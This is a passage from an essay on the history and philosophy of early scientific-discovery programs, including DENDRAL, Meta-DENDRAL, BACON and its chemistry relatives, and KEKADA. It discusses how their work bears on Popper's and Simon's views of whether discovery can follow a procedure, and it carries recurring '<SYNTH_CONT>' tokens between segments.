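In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist and former student of Simon's, was looking for a scientific problem in which to study how people form hypotheses. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, suggested finding a molecule's structure. Lederberg was working on NASA's plans to look for life on Mars, and wanted a way to identify Martian compounds that no library on Earth contained. Bruce Buchanan, who joined the project in 1966, had just written a doctoral thesis, *Logics of Scientific Discovery*, which Simon cited in his answer to Popper. A later memo, *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969), describes DENDRAL's task as "scientific induction", which meant finding the most plausible hypothesis about a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum.

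A mass spectrometer bombards a substance with electrons, which break its molecules into pieces, and then sorts the electrically charged pieces by mass. The chemist has to work out from the list of masses what kind of molecule would break up that way. Theory is of limited help, because it can be used to predict a spectrum from a structure but not the reverse.

DENDRAL worked in three stages, which its makers called plan, generate and test. Suppose, for example, that a molecule smaller than those it usually dealt with has the formula C<sub>5</sub>H<sub>10</sub>O, and so a mass of 86, and that the main peaks in its spectrum are at 43, 58, 71 and 86. The formula alone allows dozens of arrangements of the atoms.

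In the planning stage, the program looks for clues to parts of the structure. One rule from the chemists concerns ketones, compounds in which a carbon–oxygen group (CO), with mass 28, sits between two other carbon atoms. If some molecules break on one side of the group and others break on the other side, the two kinds of fragment that keep the group both include its mass, so their masses add up to 28 more than the mass of the whole molecule. Here 43 + 71 = 114 = 86 + 28, so the program infers that the molecule is probably a ketone.

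In the generating stage, the program lists every arrangement that fits the formula and contains a ketone group, of which there are only three. In the testing stage, it predicts how each would break. All three can break on either side of the CO group. If a chain of at least three carbon atoms is attached to the group, a hydrogen atom can also move from the third carbon to the oxygen while the outer two carbons break off. This reaction, called a McLafferty rearrangement, removes a piece of mass 28 and leaves one of mass 58.

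| Candidate | Arrangement | Predicted fragments | Comparison with 43, 58, 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentan-2-one | CH<sub>3</sub>–CO–CH<sub>2</sub>–CH<sub>2</sub>–CH<sub>3</sub> | 43, 58, 71 | Accounts for all three |
| 3-Methylbutan-2-one | CH<sub>3</sub>–CO–CH(CH<sub>3</sub>)<sub>2</sub> | 43, 71 | Leaves 58 unexplained |
| Pentan-3-one | CH<sub>3</sub>–CH<sub>2</sub>–CO–CH<sub>2</sub>–CH<sub>3</sub> | 57 | Accounts for none |

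The program would rank pentan-2-one first. This looks like Popper's conjecture and refutation, except that in ranking candidates the program did not throw one out for a single failed prediction, because DENDRAL's makers assumed that any single measurement might be wrong. It scored each candidate by how much of the spectrum the structure explained, and gave more weight to the heavier and stronger peaks.

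Larger molecules needed more help from the chemist. Lindsay and colleagues print a session on the formula C<sub>12</sub>H<sub>14</sub>O with CONGEN, the part of the system that generates structures. The user entered nine conditions besides the formula, including that the molecule contains a CO group in a ring of five atoms and, as an assumption, that it has no rings of three or four. The program first built 18 outline structures, which treated whole groups of atoms as single units. It expanded one kind of unit, which gave 29 structures, and then the other, which gave 47. The chemist could look through the 47 or go back to the laboratory for a measurement that would tell them apart.

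### What the makers had already decided

DENDRAL was built around an algorithm of Lederberg's that lists all the ways of connecting a given set of atoms. (The name comes from "dendritic algorithm".) The algorithm originally worked only for molecules without rings, but mathematicians in the group extended it to rings and proved that the list was complete and free of duplicates. The method resembles Gold's identification by enumeration, with the advantage that a single formula allows only finitely many structures. The true structure will be on the list if the formula is right and the molecule obeys the bonding rules that the program assumes.

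This guarantee covers the list only before the chemist or the planner restricts it. DENDRAL never proposed a molecule that contained a substructure on its "badlist", which included 20 classes of unstable arrangement. As Lindsay and colleagues wrote, "it finds only what it is looking for". They thought such biases made discovery possible, "the more the better", because the program could not otherwise reduce the list to a manageable size.

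The chemists supplied most of the biases. Early on, Lederberg showed the program to Carl Djerassi, a leading expert on mass spectrometry, who saw that it was stupid, but also that it ran. From then on, the question for the experts was "What do you know about this problem that the program does not know?" Alan Duffield, a chemist in Djerassi's laboratory, worked with Buchanan almost daily to answer it. The program eventually had about 50 rules for interpreting the spectra of particular families of compounds. Encoding all its chemical knowledge, much of which the specialists had never fully written down, took thousands of hours.

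The group also tried a method that needed less knowledge, in which a program would predict the spectrum of a candidate structure, compare it with the real one, and adjust the structure to reduce the difference. Simon's group called this kind of search *means-ends analysis*. It failed for molecules because a small change in structure can alter the spectrum drastically, so the difference between two spectra was no useful guide to what to change. DENDRAL could narrow its search only by using what chemists already knew, the other kind of guidance Simon had described.

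For families of compounds that its knowledge base covered, DENDRAL did about as well as chemists who were not specialists. Its developers also informally checked about a dozen published papers by entering the evidence that each one reported, and DENDRAL often found other structures that fitted the evidence equally well. Further experiments showed that the chemist's answer had been right in all but one case. In that case the chemist agreed that some of the program's alternatives, which he had overlooked, might be correct. So DENDRAL was better at listing possible structures than the chemists, who were better at choosing among them, presumably because they used knowledge that they had not reported or that the program could not represent.

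Few chemists ever used DENDRAL. The program helped most when it produced between a dozen and a hundred candidate structures. With fewer, the chemist could probably have solved the problem alone, and with a thousand it was still unsolved. By 1993 the complete system no longer ran on any computer, although parts of it survived in other software.

DENDRAL also benefited greatly from its subject, because chemists already described molecules as points joined by lines, and a computer can list such diagrams systematically. Lindsay and colleagues warn that most problems have no such way to list the possible answers. They consider whether a program could instead generate hypotheses as English sentences. Even with a limit of fifty words there would be far too many sentences, and the right hypothesis might be longer. The obvious ways of generating sentences also follow grammar, while the evidence concerns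 meaning.

### Rules that nobody had published

DENDRAL applied a theory of how molecules break but did not form one. Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg drew this distinction in *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, where they introduced a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, meant to produce the theory. Meta-DENDRAL's conjectures are general laws of the form "in molecules of this family, bonds in such a position break", so they bear more directly on Popper's claim than a proposed structure for one compound does.

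Meta-DENDRAL started from the spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew. For each peak, it worked out which breaks in the molecule could have produced it, using a loose set of assumptions about chemical plausibility that the group called the *half-order theory*. The theory assumed that nearly any single bond may break, but that double, triple and aromatic bonds do not. It also assumed that two bonds of the same carbon atom do not both break, and that at most two hydrogen atoms move from one fragment to another. The program then added up the evidence for each kind of break across all the molecules.

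Next the program searched for a description of where breaks occur. It began with the most general description, that any bond may break, and added one detail at a time, such as the type of a nearby atom or the number of its neighbours. It pursued a more detailed description only if the evidence supported it at least as well as the one before. In amines, which are nitrogen compounds, this kind of search leads to the rule that the bond between the carbon attached to the nitrogen and the next carbon breaks. Finally, the program looked for peaks that its rules predicted but the spectra lacked, and used these errors to correct, merge or drop rules.

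Meta-DENDRAL gets feedback during its search because it can score a half-finished rule against the data, which DENDRAL could not do with a half-finished molecule. That may be why the step from DENDRAL to Meta-DENDRAL was, in the words of Lindsay and colleagues, "surprisingly small". It needed no new method of solving problems.

The program rediscovered published rules for amines and for estrogens, a group of steroid hormones. It also found previously unpublished rules for three families of related steroids, the mono-, di- and triketoandrostanes. Buchanan and six colleagues reported the rules in 1976 in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. The group tested each set of rules by using it to predict spectra and checking how high the true structure ranked among similar molecules. This is a demanding test, since members of a family differ only in small details, but it measures success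 only within a family, and each set of rules covered only its own.

A mechanical procedure produced these new conjectures in a science with its own standards, but they were narrow. Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, objects that programs of this type, including DENDRAL, find useful generalizations but no theories, because they only connect properties that people already know about. This is fair to Meta-DENDRAL, whose rules contain only atoms, bonds and breaks, all supplied in advance. It produced no concept like Torricelli's sea of air. The objection fits DENDRAL less well. Chemists of the 1960s could not see the arrangement of atoms in a molecule, and DENDRAL inferred it from peaks on a chart, although it relied on chemists' theory to connect the two.

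### How much Simon and Popper disagreed

Simon and the makers of DENDRAL rejected the no-procedure claim and refuted it as literally stated. A procedure that proposes fragmentation rules is a procedure for having new ideas, if only small ones. A follower of Popper who replies that someone must first lay out the possibilities has given up the no-procedure claim and is defending only the no-derivation claim, as Miller did.

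The programs do not refute the no-derivation claim, because each starts with material it did not derive from the data. The letter program starts with an alphabet, DENDRAL with diagrams of atoms and bonds, and Meta-DENDRAL with both those diagrams and the half-order theory. Simon never claimed otherwise, and he also accepted the no-guarantee claim. He and his colleagues write that science has no "assembly line" for truth. Lindsay and colleagues say they have replaced the old problem of finding rules that produce true statements with the problem of finding efficient ways to pick out reasonable candidates from a suitable set.

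Aliseda goes further and argues that Popper's and Simon's accounts largely agree. In later work, Popper described science as moving from problems to deeper problems, with each theory an attempt to solve one. Simon's slogan was that scientific reasoning is problem solving. Both believed in trial and error and thought that errors are more informative than the initial data. Aliseda adds that programs apply Popper's demand for refutability within discovery by keeping a candidate theory only if a finite number of cases could refute it.

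Simon's recollections of his own research support this reading. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987), he recalls a 1935 student project on how the city of Milwaukee divided money between maintaining playgrounds and paying the people who ran activities there. Economic theory had taught him that the city would shift money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. He found nobody who reasoned that way, and the officials responsible for each use wanted more money for their own. This surprise led him to ask how people decide when they cannot calculate the best choice, a problem he was still working on 52 years later. The account fits Popper's view, since the observation surprised Simon only because it contradicted a theory he already held.

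The Milwaukee case also bears on the complaint that Simon's programs start from a problem someone else has set. Simon had found his problem there by noticing that his expectations had failed, and he believed a program could find problems the same way. But he conceded that he had not yet investigated what it would take to simulate the case.

The remaining disagreement is about where the trials come from. Aliseda takes as a motto Popper's remark that nobody will ever fully explain a creative act. Simon held that "insight" is only another name for recognition, the process by which an expert sees at once what kind of case is in front of him. He and his colleagues mocked philosophers whose account of science starts with a theory from "the brain of Zeus or some other unexamined source". Aliseda partly sides with Popper, saying that Simon does not explain the moment of insight even for small ideas.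 This criticism seems too severe for the letter sequence, where every step to the rule can be inspected, but it is right about the alphabet, which the program was given.

### The revival of the logic of discovery

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a minority of philosophers had for decades considered discovery part of their subject, and held that a theory of heuristics or problem solving was a legitimate task for the philosophy of science. Around 1980 they became a movement, known as the "friends of discovery". Thomas Nickles, an American philosopher, edited two volumes in 1980, one on the logic and rationality of discovery and the other of historical case studies. Many of the friends did not believe in a strict logic of discovery, meaning a set of rules that produces new ideas. They thought that scientists have reasons for trying one idea before another, and that philosophers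 could study those reasons.

An older candidate for such a logic was *abduction*, the American philosopher Charles Peirce's name for the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Mabsout's *Abduction and economics* treats Peirce and Simon together as sources of a method for generating explanations, against Popper's pessimism. The usual objection, which Alai takes from the philosophers Larry Laudan and Marcello Pera, is that Peirce's reasoner must already have thought of a hypothesis before arguing that it would explain the fact and is therefore worth considering. DENDRAL avoids this objection because its generator produces the structures before the program works out what they would explain, but it can do so only where somebody has built a generator.

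Laudan, who contributed to Nickles's volumes, doubted that the revival had a point. He asked why philosophers had given up the logic of discovery. According to Aliseda's summary of his answer, most writers on method wanted infallible knowledge until the early nineteenth century, so for them a theory of discovery was also a theory of justification. After about 1750, they began to seek methods for finding theories about invisible causes as well as laws about observable things. In the 1820s and 1830s, they came to accept that scientific knowledge is fallible. They could then judge a theory by testing its consequences, whatever its origin, and a logic of discovery no longer helped to justify anything. Laudan concluded that it had become irrelevant to the theory of knowledge, and that its new supporters had not explained why it should be revived.

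Aliseda replies that the theory of knowledge also covers how people acquire knowledge, so fallible search strategies are worth studying. This is true, but it doesn't address Laudan's main question, which was what a method of discovery contributes to the case for a theory. DENDRAL suggests a better answer. How strongly a chemist's evidence supports one structure depends on how many others it also fits, and the informal check on published papers found that some of these were often missing from the papers. Because the generator's list is complete, the chemist can know that no others remain. Lindsay and colleagues require completeness because without it nobody can say which hypotheses the search has excluded.

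Laudan could correctly answer that the support for A comes from the absence of rivals, whatever A's origin. But the chemist would still need to establish that there were no rivals, and in this case that meant running a procedure that generates hypotheses.

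## BACON and the programs that rediscovered known laws, 1977 to 1988

From 1977 on, Simon's group at Carnegie Mellon University wrote programs that, unlike DENDRAL, contained almost no scientific knowledge and looked for patterns in whatever data a user entered. The best known is BACON, begun by Pat Langley and named after Francis Bacon. The group gave it the kind of data that Kepler or Ohm could have had and checked whether it found their laws. A program makes a *rediscovery* when it finds a law its makers already knew.

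Langley's short 1977 paper *BACON* described a program that studied an artificial two-dimensional universe, rather like the world of balls that Popper imagined for his machine. The programmer chose the objects, their observable attributes, such as position, colour and velocity, and the laws by which those attributes changed. If a value rose steadily over time, the program defined its rate of change as a new attribute and examined that, and so got from velocity to acceleration. It never rejected a hypothesis, but recorded any counterexample as an exception or limited the hypothesis to a certain period.

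### Four rules and a table

BACON.1 works on a table with a row for each observation and a column for each quantity. Alai lists its main rules:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that it is constant.
- If two quantities are linearly related, so that their values lie on a straight line, propose that this relation always holds.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
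- If one quantity rises as the other falls, compute their product.

The rules for ratios and products add a new column to the table, and the program then applies all four rules to it as if it were measured data. Most of BACON's power comes from this repetition.

Kepler's third law is the standard example. It relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to complete an orbit. Suppose three planets have distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27 in suitable units.

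| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

Neither D nor P is constant, and the relation between them is not linear, because P rises by 7 while D rises by 3, and then by 19 while D rises by 5. D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P². This equals 1 in every row, and the program generalizes that it always does. This is Kepler's third law, that the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

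The rules work because each one tends to cancel some of the variation. In the table, the largest period is 27 times the smallest, but the largest value of D/P is only three times the smallest, and D³/P² is constant. A drop in variation is a sign that the search is making progress, like the click in Simon's safe. The program also needs checks to stop it from returning to terms it already has, for example by multiplying D/P by P and treating the result, D, as new.

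Simon and colleagues ran the same search on figures for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn. Distance (D) is in multiples of the Earth's distance and period (P) is in days, so Mercury has a D of 0.387 and a P of 87.96, and Saturn has 9.54 and 10,765. For all six planets, D³/P² is about 7.5 millionths. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people received equivalent data without being told what the numbers measured. Four found the law, using search rules similar to BACON's.

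The programmers supplied the two columns, the rule that each row describes one planet, and the operations for combining columns. Using distance from the Sun also presupposes Copernicus's arrangement of the planets. BACON.1 found the exponents itself. It also rediscovered Boyle's law from the pressure and volume of a gas, Galileo's law of falling bodies from times and distances, and a form of Ohm's law from the lengths of wires and the currents through them.

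### Measurements that do not quite fit

Real measurements contain errors, so even if a law is exactly true, no column will be exactly constant. Langley's 1977 program could not handle these errors. Later versions accept a column as constant if its values are close enough. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, illustrate this with a falling body timed at six points. Distance divided by the square of the time comes to 9.80, 9.75, 9.78, 9.83, 9.80 and 9.82, and the program proposes a constant near the average.

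Someone has to decide how much a quantity may vary and still count as constant. If the limit is too strict, the program misses the law and keeps making new columns, and if it is too loose, the program may stop at a quantity that varies little only by chance. Simon and colleagues admit that BACON.4 could ignore only small irregularities and could not take back a generalization it had made too soon.

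*The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes a sixth version, which copes much better with errors in the data. The user first enters one or more possible forms of the law, such as y = ax + b. The program starts with nine versions of this formula, with a and b each set to 1, 0 or −1, and scores each by how closely its predictions correlate with the data. It keeps the best few, changes a and b by 0.5 in either direction, keeps the best again, and continues with smaller and smaller steps until the score stops improving. If the data are very noisy, several laws may score about equally well, and the program prints them all.

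The earlier versions use the data to decide which column to compute next, so errors in the data can lead them to compute the wrong one. BACON.6 uses data only to test formulas it has already generated, which is the order Popper recommended. But the user now has to choose the form of the law as well as the variables. This brings the program closer to Hempel's curve fitting for the copper rod.

### Several variables and new properties

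BACON.2 looked for constant rates of change. BACON.3 could handle laws with several variables by first finding a simple law and then studying how its constants change. For example, the ideal gas law relates the pressure p, volume V, temperature T and amount N of a gas. The user names N, T and p as the quantities to vary, lists values to try for each, and names V as the quantity to observe. With three values for each, the program prompts for the volume at all 27 combinations.

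BACON.3 begins by varying the pressure p of a gas while holding the amount N at 1 and the temperature T at 300 kelvin. The volume V falls as the pressure rises, and their product pV is always 2,496. This is Boyle's law, but so far only for that amount and temperature. The program repeats the exercise at other temperatures, finds that pV rises with T, and computes pV/T, which is always 8.32. With twice the amount of gas, pV/T is 16.64, and with three times the amount it is 24.96. Dividing by N gives 8.32 in every case, so the program arrives at pV/NT = 8.32. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes this as representing data at several levels, where the lowest are observations and the highest are hypotheses that account for everything observed so far.

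The program can also find the law when temperature is given in Celsius, a less convenient scale. At 10, 20 and 30 degrees, pV for one unit of gas is about 2,355, 2,438 and 2,521, so it rises by 83 for every ten degrees. The values lie on a straight line that would reach zero at −273 degrees, and the law becomes pV = 8.32N(T + 273). (Langley and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the 273, but their own figures require a plus.) They point out that the program has in effect introduced the absolute scale. Nobody had entered absolute temperature as a variable, so this is a small example of what Hempel thought no rule could do, although the new variable is only the old one with a number added.

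BACON.4 goes further and postulates properties for things that the user has only named. Suppose that a battery A sends currents of 2, 4 and 6 units through three wires called X, Y and Z. The program cannot look for a formula that connects names with currents, so it assigns the numbers 2, 4 and 6 to the wires as values of a new property. So far the property is only another name for the current. But suppose that a different battery, B, produces currents of 3, 6 and 9. Dividing each current by the number assigned to the wire gives 1.5 every time, which the definition did not guarantee. The new property is the wire's conductance, the reciprocal of its resistance, and 1.5 is B's voltage if A's is 1. The program has found that current is voltage times conductance, which is Ohm's law.

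Simon and colleagues called these invented quantities *intrinsic properties*. BACON.4 also used them to rediscover inertial mass, specific heat, density and the refractive index. They often shorten the description of the data considerably. For n blocks that pull on each other through springs, recording how the accelerations of every pair compare takes about n² numbers, while giving each block a mass takes only n. For the program to find these masses, the user had to tell it that the blocks in a pair are interchangeable, so that a mass found for a block in one position holds for it in the other.

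Langley and Zytkow defend intrinsic properties by comparing them with philosophers' accounts of theoretical terms. Specific heat begins as a definition that no observation could contradict, but the law becomes testable once the program applies the same numbers to a new pair of substances. They add that an intrinsic property can always be replaced with the observations that define it. They consider this an advantage, but it is also a limitation, because Torricelli's sea of air was much more than an abbreviation for his measurements of mercury.

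One more rule in BACON.4 looked for a common divisor among the values of a property. In the chemical runs, nitric oxide, nitrous oxide and nitrogen dioxide contain 1.14, 0.57 and 2.28 grams of oxygen for each gram of nitrogen. Dividing by the common divisor, 0.57, gives 2, 1 and 4. These whole-number ratios are an example of John Dalton's law of multiple proportions, a main support for his atomic theory. From similar data on gases, the program arrived at atomic weights of 14 for nitrogen and 16 for oxygen, taking hydrogen as 1. Simon and colleagues decided that it had not thereby discovered the atomic theory of how water forms, perhaps because it had no way to represent atoms or rearrange them.

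BACON.5 (Langley, 1981) added a simple kind of reasoning by analogy. Many laws treat two objects alike. The law of momentum, for example, combines mass and velocity in the same way for both bodies in a collision. Once BACON.5 has found how one body's quantities combine, it assumes that the other's combine in the same way, and so needs fewer data. The user must specify which variables are of the same type. With this help, it rediscovered the conservation of momentum, Snell's law of refraction, Joseph Black's law for the temperature of mixtures and James Joule's law of the conservation of energy. A related program, BLACK, assumed from the start that certain quantities are conserved, and found Black's law much faster than BACON.4.

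Black's law also shows that BACON's success can depend on the order in which it varies the quantities. The final temperature of a mixture depends on the masses and starting temperatures of both liquids. BACON finds the law if it varies the temperatures first, but fails if it starts with one of the masses. For example, mixing one kilogram of water at 20 degrees with M kilograms at 40 degrees gives a final temperature of 20(1 + 2M)/(1 + M), and BACON's rules do not lead to a formula of this kind. FAHRENHEIT, a successor written by Jan Zytkow, responds to such a failure by trying that variable last.

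FAHRENHEIT also looks for the limits of each law it finds. It tries increasingly extreme values until the law fails, then repeatedly halves the gap between the last success and the first failure to locate the boundary. For 0.1 kilograms of water at 30 degrees and 5 kilograms of mercury, it finds that Black's law holds only if the mercury starts between −18 and 142 degrees. Outside those limits, the water would freeze or boil. The program contains nothing about freezing or boiling and reports only the numerical limits.

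### Acids, phlogiston and atoms

BACON needs numerical data, but scientists often find patterns before they have any. Chemists knew that acids react with alkalis to form salts long before they had numerical laws of reaction. Langley and colleagues wrote three more programs for this earlier kind of chemistry.

**GLAUBER** sorts substances into classes. In one short run, its input was twelve facts about eight substances. Four facts described the reactions of hydrochloric and nitric acid with sodium and potassium hydroxide, each of which gave a different product. The other eight were tastes: the acids are sour, the hydroxides bitter, and the products salty. The program did not contain the words "acid" or "alkali", and it treated the names of the substances as arbitrary labels.

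The program first looks for the item that occurs in the most similar facts. Here that is "salty", which occurs in four. It puts the four salty substances in a class, which we can call salts, and replaces their names with the class name wherever they occur. Several items are now tied, and the program picks one at random. If it picks sodium hydroxide, it puts hydrochloric and nitric acid, which both react with sodium hydroxide, in a second class. The two hydroxides then become the last class. Four general laws replace the twelve facts: salts taste salty, acids taste sour, alkalis taste bitter, and every acid reacts with every alkali to form a salt.

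GLAUBER found the grouping itself, but its makers had already decided that taste and reactions were worth recording, and the user sets how many of a law's predictions must be among the known facts before the program extends the law to a whole class. The program treats a missing fact as not yet observed and cannot use a fact that contradicts a law, so it can form conjectures but cannot refute them. It also never goes back to try another classification, even when one would describe the facts equally well.

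**STAHL** works out what substances are made of. It is named after the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1660–1734), who helped develop the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. The program follows a few simple rules. If A and B combine to form C, it infers that C consists of A and B. If a substance occurs on both sides of a reaction, it removes the substance from both. If the components of a substance are already known, it replaces the substance with them.

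Its makers entered two reactions in the terms that early phlogiston theorists would have used. In the first, coal and air yield matter of fire, ash and air. In the other, calx of iron (now called iron oxide), coal and air yield iron, ash and air. The program reasons as follows:

1. Removing air from both sides of the first reaction leaves coal turning into matter of fire and ash, so coal consists of matter of fire and ash.
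2. Removing air from the other reaction leaves calx of iron and coal turning into iron and ash.
3. Replacing coal with its components gives calx of iron, matter of fire and ash turning into iron and ash.
4. Removing ash from both sides leaves calx of iron and matter of fire turning into iron, so iron consists of calx of iron and phlogiston.

Modern chemistry reverses this, because iron is an element and its calx is a compound of iron and oxygen. The mistake comes from removing air as if it took no part in the reaction, and chemists of the time made it for the same reason. Langley and colleagues count the program's mistake as a success, since a model of discovery should be able to reach reasonable theories that scientists later gave up. From further reactions with sulphuric acid, the program concluded that phlogiston is the same as inflammable air, or hydrogen, as Henry Cavendish and others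 thought in the 1760s.

The method can also produce contradictions. From some reactions of mercury, which Alai traces to experiments by Joseph Priestley in 1773, STAHL infers that mercury consists of calx of mercury and phlogiston, and also that calx of mercury consists of mercury and oxygen. Together, these conclusions make mercury a component of itself. Chemists resolved the same difficulty by deciding that there were two substances, calx of mercury and "calx of mercury proper", but the program could not do this. A planned version would trace the contradiction to the reaction responsible and then reject or redescribe that reaction.

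When STAHL's makers enter reactions as the supporters of oxygen described them, the program arrives at the modern account of what substances are made of. The description therefore largely determines which theory the program produces. Anyone who reports that burning coal gives off "matter of fire" has already classified fire as a substance, and the program only works out the consequences. This clearly illustrates Popper's claim that observations depend on a point of view.

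**DALTON** works out how many atoms of each kind a molecule contains. Its input lists which substances react, what each consists of and which are elements. It assumes that a reaction neither creates nor destroys atoms, and it tries simple models before complicated ones. For water, it first tries one molecule of hydrogen, one of oxygen and one of water, with a single atom in each molecule of hydrogen and oxygen. The atoms balance if a water molecule contains one atom of each, so the program stops there, with the same wrong answer John Dalton gave.

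The result changes if the makers add a rule that ties the number of molecules to the volumes of gas that combine. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen give two of water vapour, so the program tries two molecules of hydrogen, one of oxygen and two of water. A single oxygen atom cannot be in two water molecules, so the program gives the oxygen molecule two atoms, but it keeps hydrogen molecules as single atoms and water as HO. It next considers ammonia, where three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen give two of ammonia. Three hydrogen atoms cannot be divided equally between two ammonia molecules, so the program gives each hydrogen molecule two atoms and corrects its model of water to H<sub>2</sub>O.

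DALTON is more Popperian than BACON, because it makes a guess and revises it when a case refutes it. But its makers admit that they gave it a better model of reactions than John Dalton had, since he did not distinguish atoms from molecules. The rule about volumes, which the program needs to reach the right formula, came from Amedeo Avogadro in 1811, and most chemists of his day rejected it.

Langley and colleagues hoped to combine the four programs. STAHL outputs the components of substances, which DALTON needs as input, and GLAUBER could pick out groups of compounds for BACON to compare. The researchers thought a combined system would rely less on its programmers and be less open to the criticism that they were "building in discoveries", but as of 1984 they had not built one.

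### KEKADA and the surprising result

BACON varies its quantities according to a fixed plan. Scientists usually choose their next experiment based on the results of the last one, and KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described in 1988, models that process. It simulates the work of Hans Krebs, a German biochemist who discovered in 1932 how the liver makes urea, the compound in which mammals excrete surplus nitrogen.

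Krebs and his assistant Kurt Henseleit kept thin slices of liver alive in a solution, added various substances and measured how much urea the slices produced. The amino acid ornithine increased the production of urea from ammonia far more than they had expected. Krebs followed this up and found that the liver turns ornithine into another amino acid, arginine, which then splits into urea and ornithine. The ornithine is therefore not used up, and the cycle starts again.

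KEKADA reproduces this change of direction. It predicts the results of its experiments. According to Simon, when a result doesn't match its prediction, the program treats it as a surprise and makes explaining it the new problem. A result therefore matters in KEKADA because of what the program had predicted, as in Simon's story about the playgrounds of Milwaukee, whereas BACON just adds an unexpected number to its table. Simon thought KEKADA might have saved him a lot of work in Milwaukee.

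In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Stephen Downes explains that Kulkarni and Simon took KEKADA's rules of thumb from a detailed history by Frederic Holmes, who had used Krebs's publications, laboratory notebooks and interviews with Krebs many years later. KEKADA has no laboratory, so it depends on people for the results of the experiments it proposes. With these rules and results, it arrives at the ornithine cycle by a route like Krebs's.

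That is weak evidence for the rules, which came from the episode they were supposed to explain. Applying them to other discoveries is a better test, and Simon reported in 1987 that the group had extended the program to some of these. KEKADA also models a single investigator, although Henseleit did much of the experimental work.

### What the makers claimed

In 1987 Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Zytkow published *Scientific Discovery*, a book about the BACON series and its chemical relatives. They described its aim as an empirically testable theory of the psychology of discovery. As Downes quotes them, they wanted to find "a set of mechanisms that is sufficient to account for discovery", and to show that simple ways of processing information can do this.

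"Sufficient" means that the programs' methods can produce the laws, not that Kepler or Ohm used them. Langley and Zytkow say that the programs do not follow the scientists' steps in detail, and regard them as a starting point for better historical models. Simon made a bolder claim. He said that the programs began with essentially the same initial conditions as the human discoverers and made the same discoveries, and so offered a possible explanation of how people had succeeded. Critics soon attacked the claim about initial conditions, which is doubtful because a program given a table with two well-chosen columns starts with much more than Kepler did.

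The book also responded to Popper's statement that the invention of a theory seems "neither to call for logical analysis nor be susceptible to it". It argued, as Simon had in 1973, that there can be norms for discovery. Langley and Zytkow explain that this claim is modest. They agree with Popper that no method of finding laws is deductively valid, and they do not expect a method to find the best law or even a correct one. They ask only that it tend to produce useful laws with a reasonable amount of work, so they disagree with Popper only on the no-procedure claim.

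Simon's group also thought that scientists sometimes work much as BACON does. They mention Johann Balmer, who found a formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, and Dmitri Mendeleev, who discovered the periodic table. Neither had a theory from which to derive the pattern he found, so each must have found it in the data.

None of the laws BACON found was new to science. Simon and colleagues wrote in 1981 that until such a program made at least one substantial new discovery, people could claim that the programmers had implicitly given it the knowledge it needed. They knew of no formal way to settle the question and could only recommend examining the program for assumptions tailored to its results. They had done this for BACON and judged it "reasonably free" of such assumptions.

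## What rediscovering a known law proves: the dispute of 1985 to 2004

Others were less sure than Simon's group that BACON contained no assumptions tailored to its results. Not all of them were hostile. *Computerized Creativity*, Thagard's review of the group's 1987 book, called the book exciting and remarked that the group saw nothing mysterious about creativity. Most critics accepted that the programs produce Kepler's or Ohm's law from the right table, but asked how much of the discovery was already done once someone had drawn up the table.

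The group had made both large and small claims. Simon concluded in his 1987 paper that nobody needs a separate theory of scientific discovery, because scientists are simply solving problems. But the 1987 book estimates that scientists spend only 1 to 10 per cent of their time inducing laws from data, and many of the criticisms concern what they do in the rest of their time.

### Who chose the columns

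Hempel returned to discovery by machine in *Thoughts on the Limitations of Discovery by Computer* (1985), a chapter in a book on discovery and diagnosis in medicine. He had earlier used the example of a copper rod to argue that a rule can fit the curve only after a person has picked length and temperature. The same point applies to BACON, which does far more than fit a curve but still starts after somebody has picked the problem and the variables. Alai asks why anyone studying a gas should record its pressure, volume and temperature, and not its smell or whether it burns. Kepler himself once tried to relate each planet's distance from the Sun to the density of a metal associated with the planet. BACON would apply the same rules to a table of those distances and densities as to the right table.

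Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, turned this into a general criticism of artificial intelligence. They define "high-level perception" as making sense of a mass of data in terms of concepts, and they argue that many programs skip it because their makers describe the situation by hand. BACON is one of their main examples. Kepler had many kinds of data, open to many interpretations, and in their view the neat table given to BACON could only have come from hindsight.

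A defender of BACON might answer that a separate program could prepare the table and pass it on. Chalmers and colleagues reject this because they think nobody can separate perception from the rest of thought, even in principle. In their view, how people describe a situation depends on what they are trying to do, and the description changes as they work. "Even in principle" seems too strong, since scientists often work from descriptions that others have prepared, as Kepler did with Tycho Brahe's observations. But whoever prepares the description deserves part of the credit for the discovery.

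The group partly conceded the point. According to Downes, Simon acknowledged that the BACON programs had not addressed where data come from, and presented KEKADA as an attempt to fill the gap. KEKADA chooses its own experiments, but its rules for doing so came from a history of the discovery it simulates.

### Ptolemy's table

The group also claimed that for some laws, including the law of refraction, BACON had essentially the same data as the scientists. When light passes from one substance into another it bends, and the sines of the two angles it makes with the perpendicular are always in the same ratio. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery*, a later and very critical assessment, compares BACON's data with the historical record.

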